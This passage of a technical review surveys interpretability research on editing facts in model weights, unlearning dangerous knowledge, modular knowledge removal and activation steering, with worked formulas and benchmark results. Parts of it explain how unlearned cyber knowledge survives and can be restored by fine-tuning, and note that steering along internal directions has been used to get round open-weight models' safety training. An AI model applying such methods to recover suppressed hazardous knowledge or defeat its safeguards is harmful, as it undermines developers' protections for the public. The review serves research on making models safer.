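Mehta and colleagues observe that the models tended to put known algorithms into weights instead of inventing new ones. Goworek and colleagues go further and suggest that writing weights mostly consists of this. In their account, the language model first designs a set of rules and then translates them into weights, as a compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions.

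The structure of the written networks fits this account. Astra's original Breakout network has 20,486 weights, but only 815 are nonzero. In the version that Goworek and colleagues examined, some weights are as large as 1,000, so its units act like switches. A network trained with PPO uses nearly all of its weights, and none is larger than 9. Astra and Claude each translated the written network back into Python without running it, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

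Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task for which there is no short program. Astra could not see any images. Its three attempts averaged 49.6 per cent accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82 per cent, and training a network of the same size gives 96.7 per cent. Astra used simple detectors for strokes and loops, which recognised 0s and 1s fairly well but usually failed on 9s.

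This comparison is somewhat unfair to Astra, because both alternatives used the training images. Random guessing would be about 10 per cent accurate, so Astra could turn a vague knowledge of digits into a partly working network. But the network followed hand-coded rules, so its accuracy was limited by how well they described real handwriting.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, got a similar result when they had three language models design networks to answer four-option science questions. All three chose a table of written facts, such as that hollow bones make birds light enough to fly, and a fixed procedure for looking them up. The best network answered 54.4 per cent of the questions correctly, more than small networks trained from scratch on the same kind of question. A fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which had already learned from a huge amount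 of text, scored 82.1 per cent.

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) reports the most direct comparison between networks and programs, using 20 unpublished games that no model could have seen. When the network design was fixed, networks written by the best model won 56 per cent of attempts at new levels, while Python programs written by the four strongest models won 97 to 100 per cent. When the models could design their own networks, those networks won up to 90 per cent, but 93 per cent of their weights were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two.

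Lehmann also tried to improve the written networks with PPO. This would have given them an advantage over a program, which can't learn from experience in the same way, but the first training update removed most of their success. Random changes of the same size did similar damage, so the networks failed because they worked only with very precise weights, not because PPO taught them something wrong. When Lehmann asked for more robust weights, two of three models produced networks that could tolerate about 10,000 times as much random noise, but PPO's first update was also larger for these networks and still ruined them.

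The best explanation of most of these successes is that the models compile programs. The evidence is the sparse weights, the exact translations into Python, the poor results on digits and the failure of further training. The failure of further training does not prove this by itself, since a network could be fragile for other reasons. Lehmann also tested only one standard training method, on games with a simple win-or-lose reward.

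### Writing an algorithm and reproducing what training learned

A network written for a known algorithm shows that weights can implement the algorithm, but not how a trained network would do the same task. The greatest-common-divisor network uses Euclid's method because Claude chose it, and a trained network might have learned something quite different. For modular addition, a programmer would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary, but the network that Nanda and colleagues studied had learned to use sine and cosine waves.

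The 200-word test has the same limitation. It starts with networks that a language model wrote to be understandable, so each already had a design that could be described in words. To reproduce what a trained network had learned, researchers would have to work out its algorithm from the weights, describe it, build a second network from that description alone, and check that both make the same choices, including the same mistakes. None of these experiments does that for a network produced by ordinary training. Finding the copying heads in Kundu's language models is a step towards this, but those heads are only one part of how the models predict text.

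Someone planning misuse therefore cannot yet use weight-space programming to fill in the learned detail that a circuit diagram leaves out. Anyone who can already describe an ability as a set of rules can write an ordinary program instead, and in Lehmann's games the programs won more often and ran faster than the networks whose weights were written directly.

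## Experiments that edit or delete what a model has stored

A language model can't derive from a rule that the Space Needle is in Seattle. It has to learn that fact from text and store it somewhere in its weights. Researchers have tried to change and delete stored facts, but knowing where a model stores a fact has helped them less than they expected.

### Causal tracing on one fact

Causal tracing is a kind of activation patching that Kevin Meng and colleagues developed in 2022 to find where a model carries a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The method takes three steps:

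1. The model reads the prompt normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers save its activations.
2. They add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" and run the model again. It can still tell that the prompt asks for a city, but no longer which landmark is meant, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. They repeat the noisy run, but at one word and one layer they put back the saved activations. The later layers then continue as usual.

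If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activations must carry information about the fact:

tracing effect = p(Seattle, noisy prompt with one part restored) − p(Seattle, noisy prompt)

For example, if restoring one part brought the probability back to 0.462, it would have recovered half of the probability lost to the noise. Repeating the last step for every word and layer gives a map of where the information is. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, and Hase and colleagues mostly restored five.

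Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over many facts. The MLPs with the largest effects were in the early and middle layers, at the last piece of the subject's name (here the "le" of "Needle"). This suggested that these MLPs retrieve facts about the subject once the model has processed its whole name. But the maps show only which activations carry a fact, and changing the fact permanently requires changing the model's weights.

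### Changing one matrix

Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats part of an MLP as a lookup table. The MLP first turns its input into a long list of activations, called the key k. It then multiplies the key by a matrix of weights W to produce a value v, which it adds to the running list of activations:

v = Wk

For the Space Needle, the key identifies the landmark and the value carries facts about it, including its city. To move the Needle to Paris, ROME first records the key k* that the MLP computes when it reads the name. It then searches for a value v* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP produced it. Finally, it changes W so that k* returns v*:

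W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The first bracket is the correction, the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix now gives. The rest of the fraction sets how much of this correction each key receives. The key k* receives the full correction. C, a table of statistics about the keys that ordinary text produces, limits the effect on other keys.

Suppose, for example, that each key has two numbers and C treats all directions alike. W turns the key (1, 0) into (2, 0) and the key (0, 1) into (1, 3), and the editor wants (1, 0) to return (5, 1). Adding the correction (3, 1) to the value of (1, 0) achieves this, and the edit leaves the value of (0, 1) unchanged. But a key between them, such as (0.6, 0.8), receives 0.6 of the correction, so its value changes from (2, 2.4) to (3.8, 3). In the same way, an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris could also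 shift the stored location of a landmark with a similar key towards Paris.

ROME depends on an explanation of how MLPs store facts, but the explanation doesn't supply the new value, v*. ROME finds v* by gradient descent, the same kind of search used in training. A later method, MEMIT, can change many facts at once. When it edits a single fact, it differs from ROME only in spreading the change over several layers.

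### Whether the map helps the editor

ROME works well in GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. Meng and colleagues edit layer 6 by default, because causal tracing pointed to the early layers on average. When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts one by one, many appeared to be stored elsewhere, for instance in layers 16 to 20, but ROME could still change those facts by editing layer 6.

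To find out whether the map was of any use, they traced each fact and also edited it at nine different layers. They measured success with a rewrite score:

(p after the edit − p before the edit) / (1 − p before the edit)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that makes the model certain of the false answer scores 1, and one that changes nothing scores 0. If tracing told an editor where to edit, a fact with a strong trace at layer 6 should be easier to change at layer 6 than a fact with a weak one. At that layer, the relationship was slightly negative, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

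They then measured how much of the variation in the scores the choice of layer and the tracing effect could explain. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent. Both together explained 94.8 per cent, so the tracing results added almost nothing for someone who already knew which layer was being edited.

These numbers make the result look stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures to predict from the map. The last layer presumably accounts for most of the 94.7 per cent.

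Further experiments address much of this objection, because their scores varied for reasons besides the choice of layer. Hase and colleagues compared the original task with four variants meant to bring editing closer to tracing. In one of their examples, the model completes "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Spain".

| Task | What the edit tries to do |
|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make "Sweden" more likely |
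| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely even when noise hides the subject |

The researchers attempted every task with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, one that changed a single layer and one that changed five. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation in how well the edits worked, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most with fact forcing, which has no practical use but resembles tracing most closely. Even there, an editor would have done better to always choose an early or middle layer than to follow the tracing results. In fact erasure, which is more relevant to misuse and safety, knowing where the model stored a fact did not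 help to suppress it.

The same pattern appeared in a second model, GPT-2 XL, with a second set of facts and with a tracing method that sets activations to zero. Hase and colleagues concluded that finding where a fact travels during a run is a different problem from finding where an edit will have the most effect. Since every layer adds to the same running list, an edit at one layer can override what several others contributed. Edits may also work at layers where tracing did not locate the fact because of the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described.

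A general finding from causal tracing about how models recall facts still helped people design an editing method, even though mapping each fact in detail added nothing. ROME works better on average when it edits at the last piece of the subject's name, a position identified through tracing. The experiments covered only short English statements and models of up to 6 billion weights. Hase and colleagues thought interpretability would probably improve editing eventually, and warned that better editing could help someone insert harmful beliefs or dangerous knowledge.

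### Looking for the mechanism that recalls the fact

Guo, Syed and colleagues replied in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) that methods such as causal tracing have the wrong target, because they can identify any part of the network that affects the answer, including parts that only carry a fact forward or turn it into a word. Earlier research on factual recall had described the parts that retrieve the fact. Guo and colleagues trained only those parts to forget or change facts, such as which sport an athlete plays.

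Edits made in this way held up better than edits to parts chosen by their effect on the output, both when the researchers asked for the fact in another format, such as a multiple-choice question, and when they tried to teach the model the old fact again. This fits with the earlier result because the two teams measured different things. Hase and colleagues mainly measured how strongly an edit changed the answer to a given prompt, and editing almost any layer could change it. Guo and colleagues measured whether the change lasted, which depended on where the edit was made.

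If both results are right, knowing which parts of a network do what is most useful for making thorough changes. Editing nearly any layer can make a model name the wrong city, but a developer who wants to remove a fact permanently may need to find the mechanism that retrieves it.

A successful edit is also poor evidence that the researcher has found such a mechanism. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch searched for the best change to a model's activations at chosen locations. In one case, changes at random locations worked as well as retraining the whole model. To show that a location matters, researchers therefore have to compare it with other locations, as Guo and colleagues did.

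### Weight edits guided by features

ROME begins with a sentence that the editor wants to change. Other methods begin with a feature that a sparse autoencoder has found, and then work out which weights to edit. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, did this for networks that classify images. The autoencoder's decoder shows how much the chosen feature contributes, cⱼ, to each activation j in the network's last internal layer. The edit then shrinks every weight that reads from that activation:

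w′ = w × max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)

where α sets the strength of the edit. A weight of 2 attached to an activation with c = 0.5 falls to 1 when α is 1, and to 0 when α is 2. Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the feature instead.

Flovik tested the method on a network that sorts photographs into ten classes. Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced the network's accuracy on churches to almost zero and left the other classes nearly unchanged. When a picture contained both a church and a golf ball, the edit changed the answer from "church" to "golf ball".

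The task was easy, so this result is weak evidence of precise control. Flovik adapted ROME to the same network and also tried steering its activations, and both methods worked about as well. The last layer of a classifier computes a separate score for each class, so even a person with no explanation of the network could stop it from ever answering "church" by subtracting a large constant from the church score.

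A feature shared by several classes is a better test, since no single score corresponds to it. Flovik found one that responded to towers. Suppressing it made the network worse at recognising petrol pumps, some of which are old and shaped like columns. It barely affected recognition of churches, presumably because the network could still use features such as stained glass. It also made the network slightly better at recognising chainsaws, which one would not expect from a feature named "tower". Someone who wanted to weaken one class in this indirect way would have to try the edit to learn which class it weakened.

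The evidence on feature-guided deletion in language models is mixed. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) break down MLP outputs into interpretable features, choose those connected with a concept and remove them from the weights. They report that this is more precise and reliable than existing methods. But researchers at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, intervened on several sparse autoencoder features at once and found side effects at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method. They concluded that either the autoencoders or the way of intervening would have to improve. The results may differ because success depends on how well the features match the concept and on where the intervention takes place, so neither study settles whether features are a good basis for deletion in general.

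### Transformers trained to be easy to edit

Another approach is to change the network before anyone needs to edit it. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, builds a transformer whose units work like logical conditions. Each unit in an MLP receives two numbers between 0 and 1, A and B, which measure how far two properties are present. It then computes one of

A and B: A × B

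A and not B: A × (1 − B)

If A is 0.9 and B is 0.1, the first gives 0.09 and the second gives 0.81, so the unit for "A and not B" is active.

The units are only readable if A and B stay close to 0 or 1. Oskin therefore added a penalty on each value v that is largest at one half and vanishes at both ends:

v(1 − v)

This caused a failure that the mathematics explains. If μ is the average of v over many inputs, the average penalty equals

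μ(1 − μ) − variance of v

A useful unit that is fully on for half the inputs and fully off for the rest has a mean μ of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is 0. A unit that is always off also has a penalty of 0. Training tended to produce units that were always off, which are perfectly clear but carry no information. Oskin therefore penalised any unit whose value varied too little.

In the resulting model, 78 per cent of the A and B values in the MLPs were clear and responded to the input. Edits in the deeper layers, where most of the suitable places for edits are, were 50 to 184 times more local than in an ordinary transformer, meaning that they disturbed much less of the rest of the model. With a further penalty on units that are active together, an editor could change a concept at a single unit, where it had previously involved 562. Oskin reports that the model predicted text about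 as well as an ordinary one, whereas the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues need far more computing for the same ability.

The new penalty may make the model worse at combining ideas in unfamiliar ways, because sharing units lets a network reuse what it has learned. Oskin has not yet measured this effect. Abstract concepts also remained harder to name and more spread out than concepts tied to particular words, and dangerous knowledge is more likely to resemble the abstract ones. If the method scales, anyone who has the model's weights will be able to edit it precisely, whatever they want to change. The method can't be applied to models that have already been released, because it has to shape a model during training.

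### Why deleting one part may leave the behaviour intact

Deleting part of a network often has less effect than researchers expect because other parts compensate. Tom McGrath and colleagues called this the hydra effect in 2023. When they switched off one attention layer of a language model while it was recalling facts, a later layer contributed more than before.

For example, suppose layer 10 normally adds 3 points to the score for "Seattle" and layer 14 adds 1, for a total of 4. Without layer 10, the total should fall to 1 if layer 14 doesn't change. But if layer 14 now adds 2.5, the total is 2.5, and the model may still answer correctly. A researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that layer 10 had added 1.5 points, when it had added 3.

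This happens within a single run, without any further training. The later layer changes what it does when the earlier one is missing, unlike the backup in the hand-built XOR network, where both circuits were always active. McGrath and colleagues saw the effect in a model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favours networks with substitutes for missing parts. Dropout therefore can't be the only cause. Rushing and Nanda found in 2024 that such repair is usually incomplete and varies widely from prompt to prompt, so the hydra effect makes deletion less predictable but not impossible.

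Facts are also spread over many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched off neurons in open-weight models and found that they usually had to switch off many to make a model get a fact wrong. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on their work, 15 of the 18 facts they tested required changes to between 44 and 273 neurons. When they intervened on the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, presumably because the remaining neurons still encoded a famous author from the region.

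Some neurons contribute to otherwise unrelated facts. Shone and Dunlap describe one that adds the word "John" both when the model is asked about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. Deleting this neuron to make the model worse at hacking might also make it worse at answering questions about the Bible.

### What unlearning leaves in the weights

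Most unlearning methods fine-tune the whole model, or some of its layers, instead of editing parts chosen by hand. The training continues until the model does badly on a dangerous subject and as well as before on everything else. Developers usually check the result with a test such as WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help with cyberattacks. A score near 25 per cent, the same as guessing, suggests that the model has forgotten the subject.

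Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, investigated whether unlearning had really removed knowledge from publicly released models. The study, part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, covered models that other people had put through unlearning. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento sobre* (2026), the 23 models' accuracy on the standard test fell towards the level of guessing, while their general performance held up.

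Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities a model gave to the full text of each answer, instead of having it choose between the letters A, B, C and D. In 14 of the 23 unlearned models, the right answer still ranked first for most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

A model could pass this second test without the dangerous knowledge if the wrong answers sounded less plausible. Evidence from inside the models makes that explanation less likely. 凤凰网 reports that each model has about 460,000 neurons and that, in several models, returning a few dozen of them to their state before unlearning made suppressed answers rank first again. Infobae adds that restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. A few dozen neurons could hardly have brought back so many facts if the rest of the weights no longer held them.

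Shone and Dunlap found two main ways in which unlearning hid the answers. The methods that scored best on the standard test behaved like a backdoor, a hidden response triggered by a particular kind of input. After unlearning, certain neurons were 20 to 100 times more active on text about cybersecurity but remained only weakly active on other text. Their activity added noise that disrupted the model's calculation of the answer. Two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, also shifted the models' activations on cybersecurity questions in a single direction. When the researchers removed that direction, the models ranked the right answer first on 72 to 84 per cent of questions, up from 32 to 47 per cent.

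Four other methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR) suppressed answers in the models' last layers, after the middle layers appeared to have computed the right one. These methods also increased the activity of neurons that respond to all kinds of text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50, and worsened the models' performance on other subjects.

The way people test unlearning may encourage methods that hide knowledge instead of deleting it. In WMDP-cyber, developers train the model to forget one collection of texts and then test it with questions whose answers need not appear there. A method that deleted only the facts in those texts would leave the model able to answer many of the questions, while one that disrupts its answers on anything resembling cybersecurity lowers the score on all of them. Infobae reports that Shone and Dunlap similarly conclude that a technique that truly erased the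 information might do badly on current tests.

The 14 out of 23 is a count of released models, several of which may use the same method, so it is not the failure rate of unlearning methods in general. The study also did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack. The other nine models may also still have the knowledge, because a fact can be too weak to rank first and still be easy to recover.

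Relearning tests suggest that such recovery is common. 凤凰网 describes a 2024 experiment in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts and fine-tuned them on some of those facts. They then tested the models on others that nobody could infer from these. Accuracy on the tested facts returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning. The fine-tuning could not have taught the models these answers, so the models must have kept them through the unlearning.

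Deeb and Roger's result matters more to an attacker than the map of neurons does. Restoring neurons to their earlier state requires the earlier weights, and a person who has those can use the original model. Measuring how unlearning shifted the activations also normally requires the original model. Fine-tuning requires only the unlearned model and some relevant text. The neuron study is more useful to developers, who can now check for this kind of hiding before they release a model.

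### Confining knowledge to a removable module

If knowledge spreads through a network during training and is hard to remove afterwards, developers could decide in advance where to store it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains how it works.

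GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer of a transformer and divides them into modules, one for each dangerous subject. On ordinary text, the model trains in the usual way. On a text about virology, the model can use everything it has learned to predict the next word, but training updates only the weights in the virology module. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in that module, and after training the developer can delete it or leave it in place for trusted users. With four modules, each either present or absent, one training run produces 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

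The researchers first trained a small model on children's stories sorted by topic. When they removed the module for a topic, the model performed almost exactly like one that had never seen stories on that topic. This is stronger evidence of removal than a low test score, because a model that never saw the topic has no hidden knowledge of it.

They then trained a larger model on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed the corresponding ability about as well as leaving the data out of training, without hurting the model's general performance. When they trained the reduced model on a small amount of malicious data, it resisted relearning about as well as a model trained on filtered data. A conventional unlearning method only suppressed the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning brought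 it back. GRAM matched data filtering at all seven sizes they tried, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the effect of deleting a module grew with model size.

GRAM achieves this without an explanation of how the model represents virology. The training procedure determines where the knowledge goes, so nobody has to search for it. This avoids the problem that Hase and colleagues ran into, where a model could store a fact in many different layers and knowing which ones actually held it was little help in editing it. The method also offers little to an attacker, provided the developer deletes the module before releasing the weights. If the complete model leaked, an attacker could use the module.

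Anthropic describes the work as preliminary and has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text about each subject, which may not match how much the models would help with a real task. A developer has to decide what counts as dangerous before training, and some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate the two. For instance, a model needs ordinary biology to reason about viruses, and that biology stays in the general weights after the virology module is deleted.

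## Experiments that steer behaviour through internal features

Unlike editing and unlearning, steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so switching it off restores the model's original behaviour. Researchers mostly use it to adjust general tendencies, such as formality or caution, that don't depend on a single stored fact.

Most methods choose a layer and add a fixed vector v to its activations h:

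h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model the other way.

Suppose a layer had only two activations and someone wanted the model to write emails more formally. Two formal emails produce activations of (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average to (5, 2). Two casual emails produce (1, 2) and (3, 0), which average to (2, 1). Subtracting the casual average from the formal average gives v = (3, 1).

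The model now starts a new email with activations of (2, 2). Suppose the later layers use the first number as the score for opening with "Dear", and 1.5 times the second as the score for "Hey".

| α | Activations | Score for "Dear" | Score for "Hey" | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1.5 | Hey |
| 0 | (2, 2) | 2 | 3 | Hey |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 2.5) | 3.5 | 3.75 | Hey |
| 1 | (5, 3) | 5 | 4.5 | Dear |

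The opening changes once α passes two-thirds. At α = 10 the activations would be (32, 12), far from those of any of the four emails, and a real model pushed that far tends to produce repetitive or meaningless text. The vector also contains any other difference between the two sets of emails, so if the formal ones were longer, steering would probably make the new email longer too.

### Where the vector comes from

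The vector in the example was a difference of averages. Calculating it takes a few lines of code and examples with and without the trait, but no theory of how the model represents formality. Its success is therefore weak evidence about whether understanding a model helps anyone control it.

Getting the vector from a sparse autoencoder depends more on interpretation. The autoencoder's decoder has a vector for every feature in the dictionary, so a researcher can look through the features, find one that seems to represent formality, and use its vector as v.

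Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) demonstrated this kind of steering publicly. Researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and let anyone talk to the resulting model for 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic called the intervention precise and surgical, which describes the change to the activations better than the change in behaviour, since the model brought up the bridge in reply to most questions, whether or not it was relevant.

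A single neuron can also provide the vector. Each neuron in an MLP has its own fixed list of weights w, and when its activation is a, it adds

a × w

to the running list of activations. This has the same form as αv, so every neuron already works like a steering vector that the model applies to itself in certain contexts. Someone with the model's weights can read w directly, without training an autoencoder or collecting examples.

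### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (2025) put steering up against methods that need no knowledge of a model's internals. Each method had to make a language model bring a given concept into its answers to ordinary requests. A second language model then graded each answer from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it expressed the concept (a), whether it followed the request (b) and whether it was fluent (c). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

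3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes it zero. A fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignored the request would therefore score zero.

Prompting steered behaviour best, averaging about 0.9 out of 2, and fine-tuning came second. Sparse autoencoder features averaged less than 0.2 and did worse than a simple difference of averages. This was awkward for interpretability researchers because the concepts came from descriptions of autoencoder features, which should have favoured the autoencoders.

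*Steering LLMs?* (2026) partly rebuts this. It reports that well-chosen autoencoder features steer models nearly as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. If so, the dictionaries did contain useful vectors, and the problem was how researchers picked them.

AxBench tested single answers, and many people now use models to carry out longer tasks. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, tested steering on three open-weight models of 8 to 9 billion weights: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. They compared the unmodified model, a prompt that asked for the desired behaviour, and six internal methods. Besides a difference of averages and autoencoder features, these included:

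- PCA and LAT, which look for the main direction of variation in the activations or in the differences between paired examples.
- A linear probe, which trains a simple classifier to separate good examples from bad ones and steers along the classifier's weights.
- ITI, which changes only the attention heads that best separate the examples.

The first task was to make answers obey a simple rule, such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding commas. The researchers recorded each model's activations on 1,014 questions, with and without an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase". They used the difference to make a steering vector, then tested it on 1,014 new questions without the instruction.

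In the tool-use tasks, the model had to call a tool, ask for missing information or recognise that no suitable tool was available. Another task tested whether steering improved answers to maths problems. In a safety task, the model had to judge whether an action on a computer was safe, given what had happened before.

The table shows success rates for Qwen3-8B, in percent. The last column gives the best result from five internal methods in each row, so it overstates how well any one method performs.

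| Task | No steering | Prompting | Best internal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying a rule about the answer | 3.2 | 95.6 | 39.3 |
| Making the right first decision about a tool | 32.0 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| Right decision, then the right tool call | 13.0 | 24.5 | 18.3 |
| Completing a conversation with several tool calls | 8.3 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Solving MATH-500 problems | 81.4 | 79.3 | 84.3 |
| Judging whether an action is safe | 37.2 | 46.9 | 48.3 |

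Steering performed best in four of the six rows, but by small margins. On the long tool-use conversations, its lead of one percentage point amounts to six conversations out of 600. On MATH-500, it solved eight more problems out of 280 than the unmodified model, and this gain did not carry over reliably to harder competitions. In the first row, prompting performed best by a wide margin on all three models.

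One rule was to end every answer with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!" Every internal method scored zero on it, on all three models. Constant steering can make a kind of text more likely, but it presumably can't produce one specific sentence at one specific point. The steering vectors for these rules also came from prompts containing the rules, so they were imperfect copies of instructions the model could have been given directly.

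Cai and colleagues also tried to shorten the models' reasoning without making the answers worse. On Llama, the linear probe cut the reasoning by 22.8 per cent, but accuracy fell from 50.6 to 33.8 per cent. A prompt asking for shorter reasoning cut it by 29.6 per cent, and accuracy fell only to 47.2 per cent. On Qwen, no internal method shortened the reasoning by more than 3.2 per cent, whereas the prompt shortened it by 41.5 per cent.

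The researchers tested autoencoder features only on Gemma. Steering with these features made the model follow the rules 19.2 per cent of the time, compared with 33.4 per cent for a difference of averages and 89.9 per cent for prompting. The features were the best internal method for the first decision about tools, at 46.3 per cent, but prompting reached 65.7 per cent.

A model will do all of these tasks if asked. But a model trained to refuse harmful requests may decline an instruction to be cruel or to help with a crime, and prompting then works much less well. Steering doesn't depend on the model accepting an instruction, which is why people have used internal directions to get round the safety training of open-weight models. So the benchmarks are good evidence that steering adds little control over a model that already follows instructions, but they don't measure how useful it is to an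 attacker.

### Readable features and useful features

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2025), Xu Wang and colleagues tested whether the features that are easiest to interpret are also the best for steering, as they should be if understanding gave people control. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models, varying the autoencoders' design and the number of features active at once. They then ranked the autoencoders by how interpretable their features were and, separately, by how well those features steered the model on the AxBench tasks.

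To compare the rankings they used Kendall's τ. It takes every pair of autoencoders, counts how often the two rankings agree on which is better, and subtracts how often they disagree:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.3, where identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder was also better for steering in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance, so interpretability was only a weak guide to usefulness.

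The comparison concerns whole dictionaries, not individual features, and *Steering LLMs?* disputes what Wang and colleagues found about sparsity. Still, there is good reason to expect a weak relationship, because people usually interpret a feature from the text that activates it, while steering depends on what the feature does to the output. For example, one feature may recognise French text while a different one makes the model write in French. Turning up the first might have no visible effect.

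In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found that features that described the input well rarely had a strong effect on the output. Discarding features with weak effects improved steering by a factor of two to three and made it competitive with methods that train on labelled examples. Wang and colleagues also improved steering by selecting features according to how much they changed the model's next-word predictions. Among the features selected this way, interpretability was no longer linked to steering performance.

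Measuring a feature's effect on the output is closer to trial and error than to explanation, since a person can do it without knowing what the feature means. But a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour. If that result holds up, researchers could use these connections to identify good candidates before testing any of them.

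### Steering with single neurons

Shone and Dunlap, whose work on unlearning also relied on neurons, make the same distinction between what activates a part of a model and what that part does. A neuron may respond to several unrelated kinds of text, but in the cases they sampled, it contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

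Neurons are plausible steering vectors. Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activated each neuron most, automated descriptions, and a readout of what the neuron's output contributed. The chosen neurons steered open-weight models about as well as methods that require training.

The main gain is therefore that someone with the weights and a language model to search through the neurons could steer the model without training an autoencoder or writing examples. The same kind of neuron was usually worse at detecting harmful text than a classifier trained on labelled examples, so a neuron can be a competitive way to change a behaviour but not the best way to detect it. Matching trained steering methods is also a modest standard, given how those methods fared against prompting in RealControlBench.

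Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, look for neurons that are sufficient to produce an output. Their method first makes many altered versions of a prompt and records each neuron's activation and its contribution to the answer. It then goes through the neurons in order of contribution and fixes them at a high value one by one, keeping only those that make the answer more stable. Finally, it drops any neuron that turns out to be unnecessary. The score it tries to raise, called precision, is

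the probability that the answer stays the same when the prompt changes and the chosen neurons stay fixed

and the search stops at 90 per cent.

On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, WASD reached a precision of 91.9 per cent when the model judged whether a sentence was positive and 92.6 per cent when it completed statements of fact. Fixing the three, five or ten neurons that contributed most according to Circuit Tracer, Anthropic's tool for drawing circuit diagrams, gave a precision of between 31 and 50 per cent. WASD needed only 1.5 neurons on average when the model judged sentences.

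This is a striking result for control, and it shows that the parts with the largest contributions in a circuit diagram may not be the best ones to change. It is less convincing as an explanation, because WASD fixes each neuron at 6.5 times the highest activation it recorded for that neuron. A neuron held that high might force an answer even if it normally plays a small part in choosing it. Yu and colleagues warn against setting the multiplier too high for this reason, but an answer that stays the same under all changes to the prompt could still result from overriding the model's usual computation.

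In a case study, they used the method to make Gemma reply in Chinese to English prompts. They report that this worked consistently, whereas fixing neurons from Circuit Tracer often produced English or incoherent text. A user could also just ask for Chinese, which is a harder baseline to beat than Circuit Tracer.

### Directions for character traits and emotions

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), researchers working with Anthropic built steering vectors for three traits: evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). Their automated method gives a language model a short description of a trait, and the model writes some instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The vector is the difference between the average activations for answers given under the two sets of instructions.

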